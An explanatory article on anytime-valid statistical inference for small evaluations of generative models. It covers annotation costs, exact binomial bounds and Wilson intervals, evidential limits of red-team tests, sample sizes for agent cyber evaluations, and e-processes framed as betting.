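# How many annotated cases are enough: anytime-valid inference for small evaluations of generative models

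## Why evaluations are small and what they are meant to prove

Safe anytime-valid inference (SAVI) is a family of statistical tests and estimates whose error guarantees hold no matter when you decide to stop collecting data. It suits the evaluation of generative models, such as large language models (LLMs), which produce text, code or images, because evaluators often have only a few dozen judged examples and decide as they go whether to judge more. Ordinary statistical tests assume that the number of examples was fixed beforehand.

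*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) studies a typical system of this kind, an LLM that reads a hospital's discharge summaries and social work notes and extracts facts in 28 categories, including housing, substance use and the patient's contacts. Human experts recorded the right answer in every category for 81 notes, which gives 2,268 pairs of note and category. A *case* is one such pair together with what the LLM extracted from it, and the *annotation* is the verdict on whether the extraction passed or failed. The *failure rate*, written p, is the probability that a case drawn from a stated population fails. The LLM disagreed with the experts on 12% of all pairs, ranging from 0% in the easiest category to 42% in the hardest, which records whether the patient is a high priority.

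### What an annotation costs

A qualified person has to read the note before judging what the LLM extracted from it. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for expert oncologists, whose tasks sometimes take several hours. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark of 80 cases, physicians received about 860,000 yen for roughly 80 planned hours of work. The plan allowed half an hour to write each case and fifteen minutes for each of two reviewers. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports a lower cost, about $29.50 per rubric (a list of criteria for grading a particular case). Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours over five months on 3,108 rubrics, an average of 17.7 minutes each.

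The Japanese and rubric figures cover preparing cases and criteria, so they are only a rough guide to how long a verdict takes. Still, at 17.7 minutes per case, a clinician would need about 15 hours for 50 cases and 118 hours for 400.

Long sessions also tire annotators. Yan (2025), in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, reports that people can miss as many as half of the defects after looking at hundreds of samples. He often sees agreement between annotators as low as 0.2 to 0.3 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotations also become outdated when a team changes the prompt or the model, because the system then produces new outputs that the old annotations don't cover.

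### What the practitioners' guides recommend

Zhou and colleagues describe suites of 10 to 50 cases as common practice, citing three practitioners' guides. The guides' numbers are less uniform than that and depend on what the cases are for.

Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, recommend collecting 100 varied traces (a trace is the full record of one user session) to find out how an application fails. They advise the developer to annotate at least the first 30 personally and to continue until new traces stop revealing new kinds of failure. To build an LLM judge, a model that decides pass or fail in place of a person, they recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples for each kind of failure. For routine checks, they recommend fewer. *What's a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (2025), from the same collection of questions, recommends spending half an hour reviewing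 20 to 50 outputs after any significant change, and the full collection, *AI Evals*, also recommends reviewing 10 to 20 traces a week between larger reviews.

Yan wants a larger set, with more than 200 samples and 50 to 100 failures among them. He too wants it for aligning an automatic evaluator, and it is hard to tell whether an evaluator catches failures from a set that contains only five.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic engineers, gives the number closest to Zhou and colleagues' range. It calls 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a great start, because each change to an agent tends to have a large effect early in development, and a small sample is enough to detect a large effect. It adds that more mature agents may need larger and harder sets.

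A quick review or a first test suite typically has ten to fifty cases, but none of these authors claims that this is enough to certify a failure rate. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. He also finds almost no guidance on which methods to use below 100 cases, and his own software does not report statistics below 15.

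### The parts of a statistical test

Suppose the hospital will not accept an extraction system that fails on more than 10% of cases, and an evaluator suspects that this one does. The *null hypothesis*, the claim that a test tries to reject, is here that the failure rate is no higher than the limit p0 = 0.10. The evaluator draws n = 50 cases at random and counts the failures.

The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if p were exactly p0. Ten failures in 50 give a p-value of 0.025, and nine give 0.058. By convention the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at most alpha = 0.05, so rejection in this test requires at least ten failures.

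Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a *Type I error*. Here it would mean concluding that a system fails to meet the limit when it does, and alpha is the maximum permitted probability of this error. The actual probability in this test is at most 2.5%, because failures come in whole numbers and no cutoff gives a probability of exactly 5%.

*Power* is the probability that the test rejects a false null hypothesis, and it depends on how far the true failure rate is above the limit. With 50 cases, the power is 96% if the system fails 30% of the time and 56% if it fails 20% of the time. At 12%, the rate in the hospital data, the power is 7%, so an evaluator with 50 random cases would fail to reject 93% of the time even though the system is over the limit. Failing to reject therefore does not show that the system is acceptable.

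### Three claims that need different amounts of data

Small samples best support the claim in that example, that a system fails more often than a limit allows. Failures are rare when a system is good, so even a few are strong evidence against it. Four failures in the first ten cases would give a p-value of 0.013.

A similar claim is that a *failure mode* exists, meaning that performance falls below a threshold on some group of inputs that makes up at least a stated share of the population. For the hospital notes, Zhou and colleagues set the share at 5% and the accuracy threshold at q = 0.83, which is a failure rate of p0 = 1 - q = 0.17. A single category is one pair in 28, or 3.6%, so a bad category counts only together with others. In a separate simulation with exam questions, a tester who knew in advance which group was weak could establish the failure mode with as few as 15 to 25 cases.

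Before a release, a team usually wants to show the opposite, that the failure rate is *below* a limit, and this takes many more annotated cases. The null hypothesis is now "the failure rate is 10% or more", and the evidence against it consists mostly of clean cases, meaning those that did not fail. But a system that fails 10% of the time also produces mostly clean cases, and it will pass ten random cases in a row with probability 35%.

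Yan gives the example of a product that must have fewer than 5% defects. If 3% of 200 samples are defective, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 5.4%, so the result is inconclusive. With 400 samples and the same defect rate, the upper end falls to 4.7% and the requirement is met. A sample of 400 is eight times the largest suite in the 10-to-50 range, and the example assumes a defect rate well below the limit.

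An evaluation may also be meant to show that system A fails less often than system B. The sensible design runs both on the same inputs, and then only the inputs on which their verdicts differ help show which is better. If A fails on 10% of inputs, B fails on 16%, and both fail on the same 6%, then among 50 inputs we would expect about five on which only B fails and two on which only A fails. If the two systems were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least that favourable to A would occur 23% of the time, so this evidence is too weak to justify switching systems.

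But if a new prompt fixes ten of the 50 outputs and breaks none, the same calculation gives 1 in 1,024. The Anthropic engineers' advice assumes effects of that size, and it is right in those cases. It does not apply to choosing the best of many close candidates. Arawjo gives the example of a developer choosing among 8 models and 5 prompts with 30 test cases. That makes 40 combinations and 780 possible pairs, and some pairs will look different by chance.

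### What happens when the evaluator keeps looking

All the probabilities so far are calculated for an evaluator who fixes n in advance, annotates that many cases and computes the p-value once. At these annotation prices, few people work that way. Most look at the results after ten cases and, if the answer seems clear, stop to save the cost of annotating the other forty.

Take the hospital's limit of 10% again, and let the true failure rate be exactly 10%, so that every rejection is a Type I error. The evaluator computes the ordinary p-value after every ten cases and stops as soon as it is 0.05 or less. The exact binomial probabilities are these:

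| Cases annotated | Failures needed to reject | Chance of rejecting if this were the only look | Chance of having rejected by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 5 | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| 30 | 7 | 2.6% | 5.6% |
| 40 | 8 | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| 50 | 10 | 2.5% | 7.8% |

Each look alone stays within the 5% limit, but the procedure as a whole exceeds it, with an error rate three times that of a single look at 50 cases. Looking after every case, up to the same maximum of 50, raises the error rate to 13.5%.

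This happens because some systems that are exactly at the limit have an unlucky early run. In many of these cases the observed rate would move back towards 10% if annotation continued, but an evaluator who stops during the run records only the unlucky result.

For normally distributed measurements, where the p-value can be exactly 5%, testing at the 5% level at five equally spaced looks gives a false positive rate of about 14%. Five independent experiments would give 23%. Repeated looks give a lower rate because each one reuses the earlier data. The rate keeps rising with more looks, and Zhou and colleagues note that someone who checks the p-value continuously and never has to stop will reject a true null hypothesis with probability one.

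### Choosing when to stop and choosing what to annotate

*Optional stopping* means deciding whether to continue after seeing the results so far. *Adaptive selection* means choosing the next case to annotate based on earlier annotations. Practitioners tend to do both at once, which makes them easy to confuse. Husain and Shankar's procedure uses both. The reviewer stops after learning nothing new from further traces, and after the first 30 traces an AI agent searches the pool for cases that resemble the failures found so far. Yan likewise suggests running an automatic evaluator over unlabelled data and sending the likely failures to human annotators first.

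Optional stopping invalidates the usual calculation of the error probability, but the cases are still random draws from the hospital's notes and the failure rate in question is still p. E-processes correct the calculation because they are running measures of evidence that remain valid whenever the evaluator stops.

Adaptive selection changes which failure rate the annotated cases estimate. Suppose the extraction system fails on 8% of all cases, under the 10% limit, but on 32% of cases in the patient contacts category (that category's rate in Zhou and colleagues' data). The evaluator notices a couple of early failures there, decides to annotate exactly 50 cases from that category, and computes the p-value once at the end. Even without peeking, this test has a 98% chance of rejecting the hypothesis that the failure rate is 10% or less. The rejection is correct for patient contacts but wrong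 for the system as a whole.

If an evaluator selects cases arbitrarily, neither a different stopping rule nor more cases selected the same way will make them a valid test of average performance. Zhou and colleagues accept this limit and instead test whether a failure mode exists anywhere. An evaluator who also wants to know the overall failure rate, p, needs some randomly sampled cases. *AI Evals* recommends including a few random traces in every batch so that the reviewer has a chance of finding kinds of failure that the current search would miss. If the evaluator records which traces were random, they are also the part of the batch that provides direct evidence about p.

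## What 10 to 50 cases show when the number is fixed in advance

If the evaluator fixes n in advance and reads the result once, the number of failures in n random cases follows the binomial distribution, so they can calculate exactly what the result implies about the failure rate, even with ten cases.

### When no case fails

A random case is clean with probability 1 − p, so n random cases are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If the failure rate is 10%, 50 clean cases in a row have a probability of 0.5%, and an evaluator who sees them can rule that rate out. If it is 3%, they have a probability of 22%, so 3% remains quite possible. The 95% upper bound is the rate on the borderline, where a clean result has a probability of exactly 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives

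upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Cases, all clean | Exact 95% upper bound on p | Shortcut 3/n | Chance of this result if p is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 36% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 21% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% | 13% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 8% |

The shortcut is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in the medical journal JAMA in 1983. It works because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np) when p is small, and e^(−np) falls to 5% when np is 2.996, or about 3. With more than 30 cases, the shortcut is accurate to about a percentage point, according to *The First Positive* (2022). It differs from the exact value by half a point at 30 cases and by four points at ten.

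These bounds are one-sided, so they put the whole 5% error on one side. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end, so its upper end after 50 clean cases is 7.1% instead of 5.8%. Anyone who reports a bound should say which kind it is.

The 95% describes the procedure, which gives a bound below the true failure rate p at most 5% of the time, whatever p is. A 95% probability that p is under 5.8% is a different claim and would require a prior, a statement of how plausible each rate was before seeing the data. With no failures, the choice of prior matters a lot. After 50 clean cases, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely puts the 95% point at 5.7%, while Jeffreys' prior, another standard way of expressing ignorance, puts it under 4%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) therefore recommends putting real prior knowledge into the calculation, and warns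 that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in further calculations.

An upper bound on the failure rate is useful for checking a system against a limit, but it is a poor estimate of the rate itself. *The First Positive* gives the example of a medical test that had produced no false positives in 13,000 results. A person who tested positive had a 1.7% chance of having the condition if the false-positive rate was set to its upper bound of 3/13,000, and a 100% chance if it was set to its lower bound of zero.

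### What a claim costs, and what a failure adds

To claim that the failure rate is below a limit p0, an evaluator needs to bring the upper bound down to p0. This takes at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p0) cases, rounded up, with no failures. That is 14 cases for a limit of 20%, 29 for 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. A suite of 50 cases can't establish a failure rate below 5%, even if the system passes all of them.

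A plan that allows no failures uses the fewest cases, but good systems often fall foul of it. If the true rate is 1%, 59 cases are all clean only 55% of the time, so the evaluator would fail to certify a system five times better than the limit in 45% of attempts. Allowing a few failures raises the power and needs more cases:

| Failures allowed | Cases to claim p < 20% | p < 10% | p < 5% | p < 1% | Power of the 5% test if p is really 1% |
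|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 29 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 22 | 46 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 30 | 61 | 124 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 37 | 76 | 153 | 773 | 93% |

Increasing the number of cases from 59 to 124 raises power from 55% to 87%. At the 17.7 minutes per case mentioned earlier, the extra cases take about 19 hours of a clinician's time.

An evaluator with exactly 50 cases can claim a failure rate below 10% after at most one failure, and a rate below 20% after at most five. The 10% test has 74% power if the true rate is 2%, but only 28% if it is 5%. The 20% test has 96% power at a true rate of 5% and 62% at 10%. So 50 cases are usually enough to show that a very good system is below a loose limit, but usually not enough to show that a system is below a strict limit when its true rate is only somewhat lower.

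Each row of the table is a separate plan, and the evaluator has to choose one before starting. If the evaluator plans for 59 cases and extends to 93 after seeing one failure, the probability of a false claim rises from 4.8% to 7.5% for a system that fails exactly 5% of the time, even though 93 cases with one failure would pass if planned in advance. Continuing to 124 after a second failure raises it to 9.3%. Anytime-valid tests allow such extensions but require more cases without a failure.

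### Why the usual error bars fail

Most error bars in published evaluations come from a different formula:

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n).

The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution. This approximation becomes inaccurate when there are few cases and few failures.

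The formula does worst when no failures are observed. It then gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly suggests that the system never fails. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) pointed out for clinical studies that the common approximate methods do not apply when no adverse event occurs. A system with a 5% failure rate has no failures in 20 cases 36% of the time, so at least 36% of these "95%" intervals miss the true rate. The figure is the same for a system with a 2% failure rate tested on 50 cases. One failure in 20 cases produces an interval from −4.6% to 14.6%, whereas the exact two-sided (Clopper-Pearson) interval runs from 0.1% to 24.9%.

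Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using the CLT for LLM evaluations with fewer than a few hundred datapoints. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each one, generated 200 artificial datasets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They computed intervals by several methods and counted how often each contained the true accuracy. The 95% CLT intervals contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often in smaller datasets. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed cases, also contained it too rarely, and Arawjo likewise warns against them for small evaluations.

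The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the normal approximation gets worse away from the middle of that range. The average therefore usually understates the problem for systems close to release, whose accuracies tend to be near the end. Bowyer and colleagues also found the defects in real results from a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15, where some CLT intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

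Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson score interval contains every failure rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error computed from p instead of the observed rate. For one failure in 20, it runs from 0.9% to 23.6%. The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, updates it with the observed result, and takes the interval from the updated distribution, which requires one line of code. Both came close to 95% coverage at every sample size in the simulation. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide for routine use.

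*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) ranks the intervals similarly but is less critical of the exact interval. In its simulations, the Wald interval's coverage was consistently below 95%, while the exact interval's was almost always above, with a modest increase in width. The Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 points of 95%, with a low of 89% at 11 cases and an accuracy of 95%. Two failures in 11 give a Wilson interval that starts at 5.1%, just above the true failure rate of 5%, so the interval misses the true rate whenever there are two or more failures, which happens about 10% of the time.

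The Wilson interval is a good choice for describing how a system did, but an evaluator certifying a system against a limit should keep the exact bound. By the one-sided Wilson formula, 52 clean cases are enough to claim a failure rate below 5%. But a system that fails exactly 5% of the time produces 52 clean cases in a row with probability 6.9%, so the claim's real error rate is above the nominal 5%. The exact bound requires seven more clean cases, which bring the error rate below 5%.

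### How much evidence a clean result carries

An upper bound gives a yes-or-no answer at a fixed error rate. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) instead asks how much a result should change the beliefs of someone undecided between two particular failure rates. She studies red-team evaluations, in which testers send a model adversarial requests and count harmful outputs, but the same arithmetic applies to any kind of failure.

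Call the unacceptable rate p0 and the acceptable one p1. The *likelihood ratio* of a result is its probability under one rate divided by its probability under the other. For n clean cases, the ratio in favour of the acceptable rate is

((1 − p1) / (1 − p0))^n.

Multiplying the odds that someone gave to the acceptable rate beforehand by this number gives the odds they should hold afterwards. (Kaur writes the fraction the other way up, so that a clean result gives a number below 1.)

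The number of cases limits how far any outcome of the evaluation can shift these odds, and Kaur calls that limit the *evidential ceiling*. In the direction of safety, a result with no failures reaches the ceiling, because every failure weakens the case for the lower rate. Rescoring or summarising the same results later cannot raise the ceiling.

Kaur mostly sets p1 at half of p0, since a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim. With 50 cases, her formulas give these factors:

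| Rates compared (p0 and p1) | 50 clean cases | One failure in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 15 times towards the lower rate | 7 times towards the lower rate |
| 5% and 2.5% | 3.7 times towards the lower rate | 1.8 times towards the lower rate |
| 1% and 0.5% | 1.3 times towards the lower rate | 1.6 times towards the higher rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.03 times towards the lower rate | 1.95 times towards the higher rate |

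In the top row, a result with no failures is strong evidence, since a system that fails 10% of the time should have failed about five times. In the bottom row, the same result is almost no evidence, because both systems would almost always produce it.

Turning the formula round gives the lowest rate at which a clean result is worth having. To move the odds by a factor k with n cases, p0 has to be above roughly

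ln k / (n × (1 − p1/p0)).

With 50 cases and p1 at half of p0, the exact boundary is 2.7% for a doubling of the odds and 8.6% for a tenfold shift. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the most anyone could feasibly run, and at that size the boundary for a doubling is about 0.0014%, or one in 70,000. She argues that for harms rarer than that, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. She doesn't claim that any particular harm is below the boundary, because nobody has measured the rates well enough.

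The boundary depends on which failure rates the evaluator compares. Fifty clean cases shift the odds away from a 5% rate by a factor of 3.7 when the alternative is 2.5%, and by a factor of 13 when the alternative is a system that never fails. Kaur uses the more demanding comparison, with half the rate, so her sample sizes are larger than those of the exact bound. At a rate of 1%, she calculates that 299 clean cases keep the probability of a false certificate below 5%, while a tenfold shift in the odds takes 458 and a hundredfold shift 915. She chooses between these shifts by how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a release unnecessarily. A regulator who considers the unsafe release 100 times worse, and who starts out undecided, needs the hundredfold shift.

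Kaur also calculates when a single failure is stronger evidence than no failures. If p1 is half of p0, the two results are equally strong evidence when p0 is about 0.69/n. This threshold is 1.4% for 50 cases and 0.13% for 520, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Below the threshold the single failure is stronger evidence, and above it the result with no failures is. Her summary, that a result with no failures can outweigh a failure, is less surprising than it sounds. At twice the threshold, one failure favours neither rate, and above that it favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would be expected to produce more failures. In the top two rows of the table, both results therefore favour the better system, and the one with no failures does so more strongly.

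The comparison changes if the question is whether the system can produce a certain harmful output at all. One reproducible example nearly settles that question, but no number of clean cases does, because a system that fails very rarely would also look clean.

Under this formula, an evaluator can still get more from few trials by using a procedure that better separates good systems from bad ones. If an expert's attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. Matching that would take about 4,400 passive prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. Kaur gives these success rates as an illustration, and a real evaluator would have to measure them on models already known to be safe or unsafe. A whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply.

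### Ten attempts each: a comparison of two systems

Evaluators of AI agents often have fewer trials than evaluators of text, because each attempt is long and expensive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures cyber skills on simulated company networks. One of these tests, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10.

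The success rate doubled, but ten attempts per version are too few to estimate either rate precisely. The exact 95% interval is 7% to 65% for the earlier version and 26% to 88% for the newer one. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are equal, so the comparison needs a separate test. Given nine successes in 20 attempts, Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would divide them between two groups of ten at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. The result is 37%, well above the 5% threshold for calling the versions different.

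Because the older version succeeded in 3 of its ten attempts, the newer version would have needed 9 successes in ten for the difference to be significant. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts per version would give a significant result only 12% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take roughly 50 attempts per version.

Fisher's test is conservative with so few attempts, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian comparison. With their prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely for both versions, the probability that the newer checkpoint is better is 90%, but the 95% interval for the improvement is about −13 to +60 percentage points. The newer version is probably better, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. AISI had other grounds for calling its results stronger, including 3 completions in 10 attempts at a second network, "Cooling Tower", which no model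 had solved before. It also cautions against reading any single benchmark result as a precise measure.

Large differences take fewer cases to detect. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models in its title solved a harder network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 11 of 11 and 12 of 12. He gives no number of attempts for the older model, but even if it had only three, Fisher's test would put the probability of such a split by chance at 0.3% or less. A dozen runs are therefore plenty to show that the newer models are better at this task, but not enough to show that they are reliable, because 12 successes in 12 runs only establish a success rate above 78%, by the same formula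 as for clean cases.

All of these intervals describe one network under one set-up. Mathur reports that a configuration error on the harder network gave the models more access than AISI had intended, and more runs would not correct that. Repeated attempts also give more information about the task being repeated than about tasks in general. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites a finding from code evaluation that pooling repeated runs into one binomial interval makes it about twice as wide as it should be for the problems tested and about half as wide as it should be for new ones.

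Comparing systems also takes more data than certifying one. Kaur calculates that AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough to show that a model's harm rate is below 1% if every output is harmless. An evaluator would need about 3,700 prompts per model to distinguish a harm rate of 0.5% from one of 1% with 80% power.

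## How e-processes allow testing to stop at any time

Scientists in other fields also extend fixed-sample tests after seeing the results. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, give the example of a well-known psychology experiment on "power posing". The team tested about 25 people, then 10 more, then 7, then 5, and checked for an effect along the way. The lead author later disavowed the result and recalled that testing people this way "seemed like saving money".

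With an e-process, an evaluator can stop testing at any time and keep the Type I error at or below 5%. The evaluator updates the evidence after every case and rejects the null hypothesis once it reaches 20.

### Evidence as the winnings of a bet

Shafer's (2019) *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* describes a statistical test as a bet against the null hypothesis. Suppose a developer claims that a system fails on at most 15% of cases, and an evaluator doubts it. The evaluator starts with one unit of play money and, before each case, puts all of it into a bet that would be fair if the failure rate were exactly 15%. If the developer is right, no betting strategy reliably makes money. If the evaluator turns one unit into 25, either the claim is false or the evaluator was very lucky.

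To set the terms of the bet, the evaluator picks a failure rate p1 that seems more plausible, say 40%. Each result then multiplies the money by its probability under p1 divided by its probability under p0:

failure: p1 / p0 = 0.40 / 0.15 = 2.67

clean case: (1 − p1) / (1 − p0) = 0.60 / 0.85 = 0.71

The bet is fair at 15%, because 0.15 × 2.67 + 0.85 × 0.71 = 1. The evaluator reinvests everything each time, so the multipliers accumulate. Here is what happens if the first six cases are a failure, a clean case, a failure, a clean case and two more failures:

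| Case | Result | Multiplier | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 2 | Clean | 0.71 | 1.88 |
| 3 | Failure | 2.67 | 5.02 |
| 4 | Clean | 0.71 | 3.54 |
| 5 | Failure | 2.67 | 9.45 |
| 6 | Failure | 2.67 | 25.2 |

The evidence passes 20 at the sixth case, so the evaluator can stop there and reject the developer's claim. The multipliers are likelihood ratios, which Kaur also uses to compare how well two failure rates explain a result.

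### What e-values and e-processes are

An *e-value* is a statistic that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution that the null hypothesis allows. The expected value is the mean over imagined repetitions of the whole experiment. A large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis because it would be rare if the hypothesis were true.

The developer's claim covers every rate up to 15%, so the multiplier has to average at most 1 at all of these rates. If the true rate is p, the average is

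p × 2.67 + (1 − p) × 0.71 = 0.71 + 1.96p.

This average equals 1 at 15%, 0.90 at 10% and 0.80 at 5%. It falls as p falls because a failure multiplies the e-value by more than a clean case does, which is true whenever p1 is above p0. The evaluator can therefore test the whole range by calculating the bet only at 15%. Ramdas and colleagues add that if the true rate is p1, no other e-value for this null hypothesis is expected to grow faster, in a sense explained below.

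The same construction can also show that the failure rate is *below* a limit. The evaluator picks a p1 under p0, so each clean case adds only a little evidence and each failure reduces it.

An *e-process* is a sequence of such measures, one after each case, that gives an e-value whenever the evaluator stops. The decision to stop can depend on anything seen so far, but not on results still to come. This is a stronger requirement than having an e-value at each fixed number of cases. For example, the evaluator in the first section, who tested a 10% limit after every ten cases, could score each look 20 if the ordinary p-value is 0.05 or less and 0 otherwise. The score at any single look is an e-value, because the chance of a 20 is at most 5%. But the chance of at least one 20 by case 50 is 7.8%, so if the evaluator stops at the first 20, the average score is 20 × 0.078 = 1.56, above the maximum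 of 1 for an e-value.

The product of likelihood ratios does not have this problem. If the null hypothesis is true, the next multiplier averages at most 1 whatever has happened so far, so the expected product after the next case is no more than the current product. Stopping is equivalent to multiplying by exactly 1 from then on, so no stopping rule can raise the product's average above its starting value of 1.

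### Why the threshold is 20

In 1939, the mathematician Jean Ville proved that a gambler who starts with one unit in such a game has a probability of at most 1/k of ever reaching k units. This result, called *Ville's inequality*, implies that an e-process has a probability of at most alpha of ever reaching 1/alpha when the null hypothesis is true.

The proof starts with an evaluator who stops when the evidence first reaches 20 or after N cases, whichever comes first. The evidence at that point is an e-value, so its average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The evidence is never negative, so if it reaches 20 with probability x, its average is at least 20x. Therefore x is at most 1/20, or 5%. This bound holds for every N, so it also holds for an evaluator who sets no maximum number of cases.

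With alpha = 0.05, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis as soon as the e-process reaches 1/alpha = 20. The chance of a false rejection is at most 5% over any number of cases, compared with 13.5% within 50 cases for an evaluator who checks the ordinary p-value after every case. It is usually a bit lower than 5%, because the e-process moves in jumps and can overshoot 20. In the example, it went from 9.45 straight to 25.2. A bet that returned exactly 20 at that point could have returned more for other sequences of results.

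An evaluator who runs out of money at the fifth case, with evidence of 9.45, can't reject at the 5% level. But they or another team can later test new cases and continue from 9.45. Ramdas and Wang (2024) explain in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that ordinary p-values are hard to combine in this way because whether the second study is run may depend on the result of the first. They also warn that e-processes don't protect against cherry-picking. The guarantee is lost if someone drops the first few clean cases or reports only the best of several batches.

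### How fast the evidence grows

Evidence accumulates by multiplication, so its natural logarithm accumulates by addition. If the true failure rate is p1, the average amount added per case is

KL = p1 × ln(p1 / p0) + (1 − p1) × ln((1 − p1) / (1 − p0)).

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of p1 from p0 measures how easily data can distinguish the two rates, and it is zero when they are equal. For 40% against 15%, it is 0.4 × 0.981 − 0.6 × 0.348 = 0.183, so the evidence typically grows by about 20% per case.

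To reject, the evaluator needs the logarithm to reach ln 20, or about 3.0. A result called Wald's identity states that the average total at the time of stopping is the average number of cases multiplied by the average amount added per case. Dividing gives

average number of cases ≈ ln(1/alpha) / KL = 3.0 / 0.183 ≈ 16.

The true average is higher because the evidence overshoots 20. The last failure can push the logarithm of the evidence at most 0.98 past the threshold, so the average is between 16.3 and 21.7 cases. The evaluator was lucky in the six-case example, because a system with a 40% failure rate would typically fail on two or three of six cases, not four.

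Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, checked the formula by simulating 200,000 tests of a 50% rate when the true rate was 65%. The formula predicts that the e-process will take an average of 65.6 observations to reach 20, and the simulated average was 68.2. The standard deviation was 53, so a single test could be much shorter or longer, and an annotation budget set at the average may be too small.

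The evaluator maximizes the average logarithm of the payoff because the bet with the highest average payoff can lose everything. Suppose the true rate is 40% and the evaluator bets on p1 = 100%. A failure multiplies the money by 6.67 and a clean case multiplies it by zero. The average multiplier is 2.67, compared with 1.49 from betting on 40%, but the first clean case wipes out the evidence for good. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm". The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so maximizing the average logarithm rules out any bet that could lose everything. Shafer credits the argument to J. L. Kelly, who pointed out in 1956 that the logarithms add up in repeated bets, so their average determines long-run growth. The likelihood ratio for the true rate has the highest average logarithm of any bet.

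But the evaluator doesn't know the true rate, and a poor choice of p1 can require many more cases. This table shows the growth when the evaluator tests a 15% limit by betting on 40%, next to the growth from betting on the true rate. The numbers of cases ignore the overshoot.

| True failure rate | Log growth per case, betting on 40% | Cases to reach 20, betting on 40% | Cases to reach 20, betting on the true rate |
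|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.082 | usually never | 332 |
| 30% | 0.050 | 59 | 42 |
| 40% | 0.183 | 16 | 16 |
| 50% | 0.316 | 9.5 | 8.9 |

If the true rate is 20%, the developer's claim is false, yet the evidence against it shrinks in most runs. The average multiplier is still above 1, at 1.10, because of a few very lucky runs. The bet on 40% grows only if the true rate is above about 26%. Polson and colleagues show that, in general, the growth per case is the divergence of the true rate from p0 minus its divergence from p1, so evidence accumulates only if the true rate diverges less from p1 than from p0.

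### Three ways to choose the bet

The evaluator can fix p1 at one failure rate before starting. This works best when there is a good reason for the choice, such as results from an earlier version of the system. The smallest failure rate that would matter in practice is also a reasonable choice. Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, a comment on Shafer's proposal, objects that a betting score needs a justification in terms of the study's goals, because there are infinitely many possible scores. Choosing the smallest rate that matters provides that justification. He is also concerned that the assumptions about sampling are uncertain, and that concern applies to e-processes as much as to any other test.

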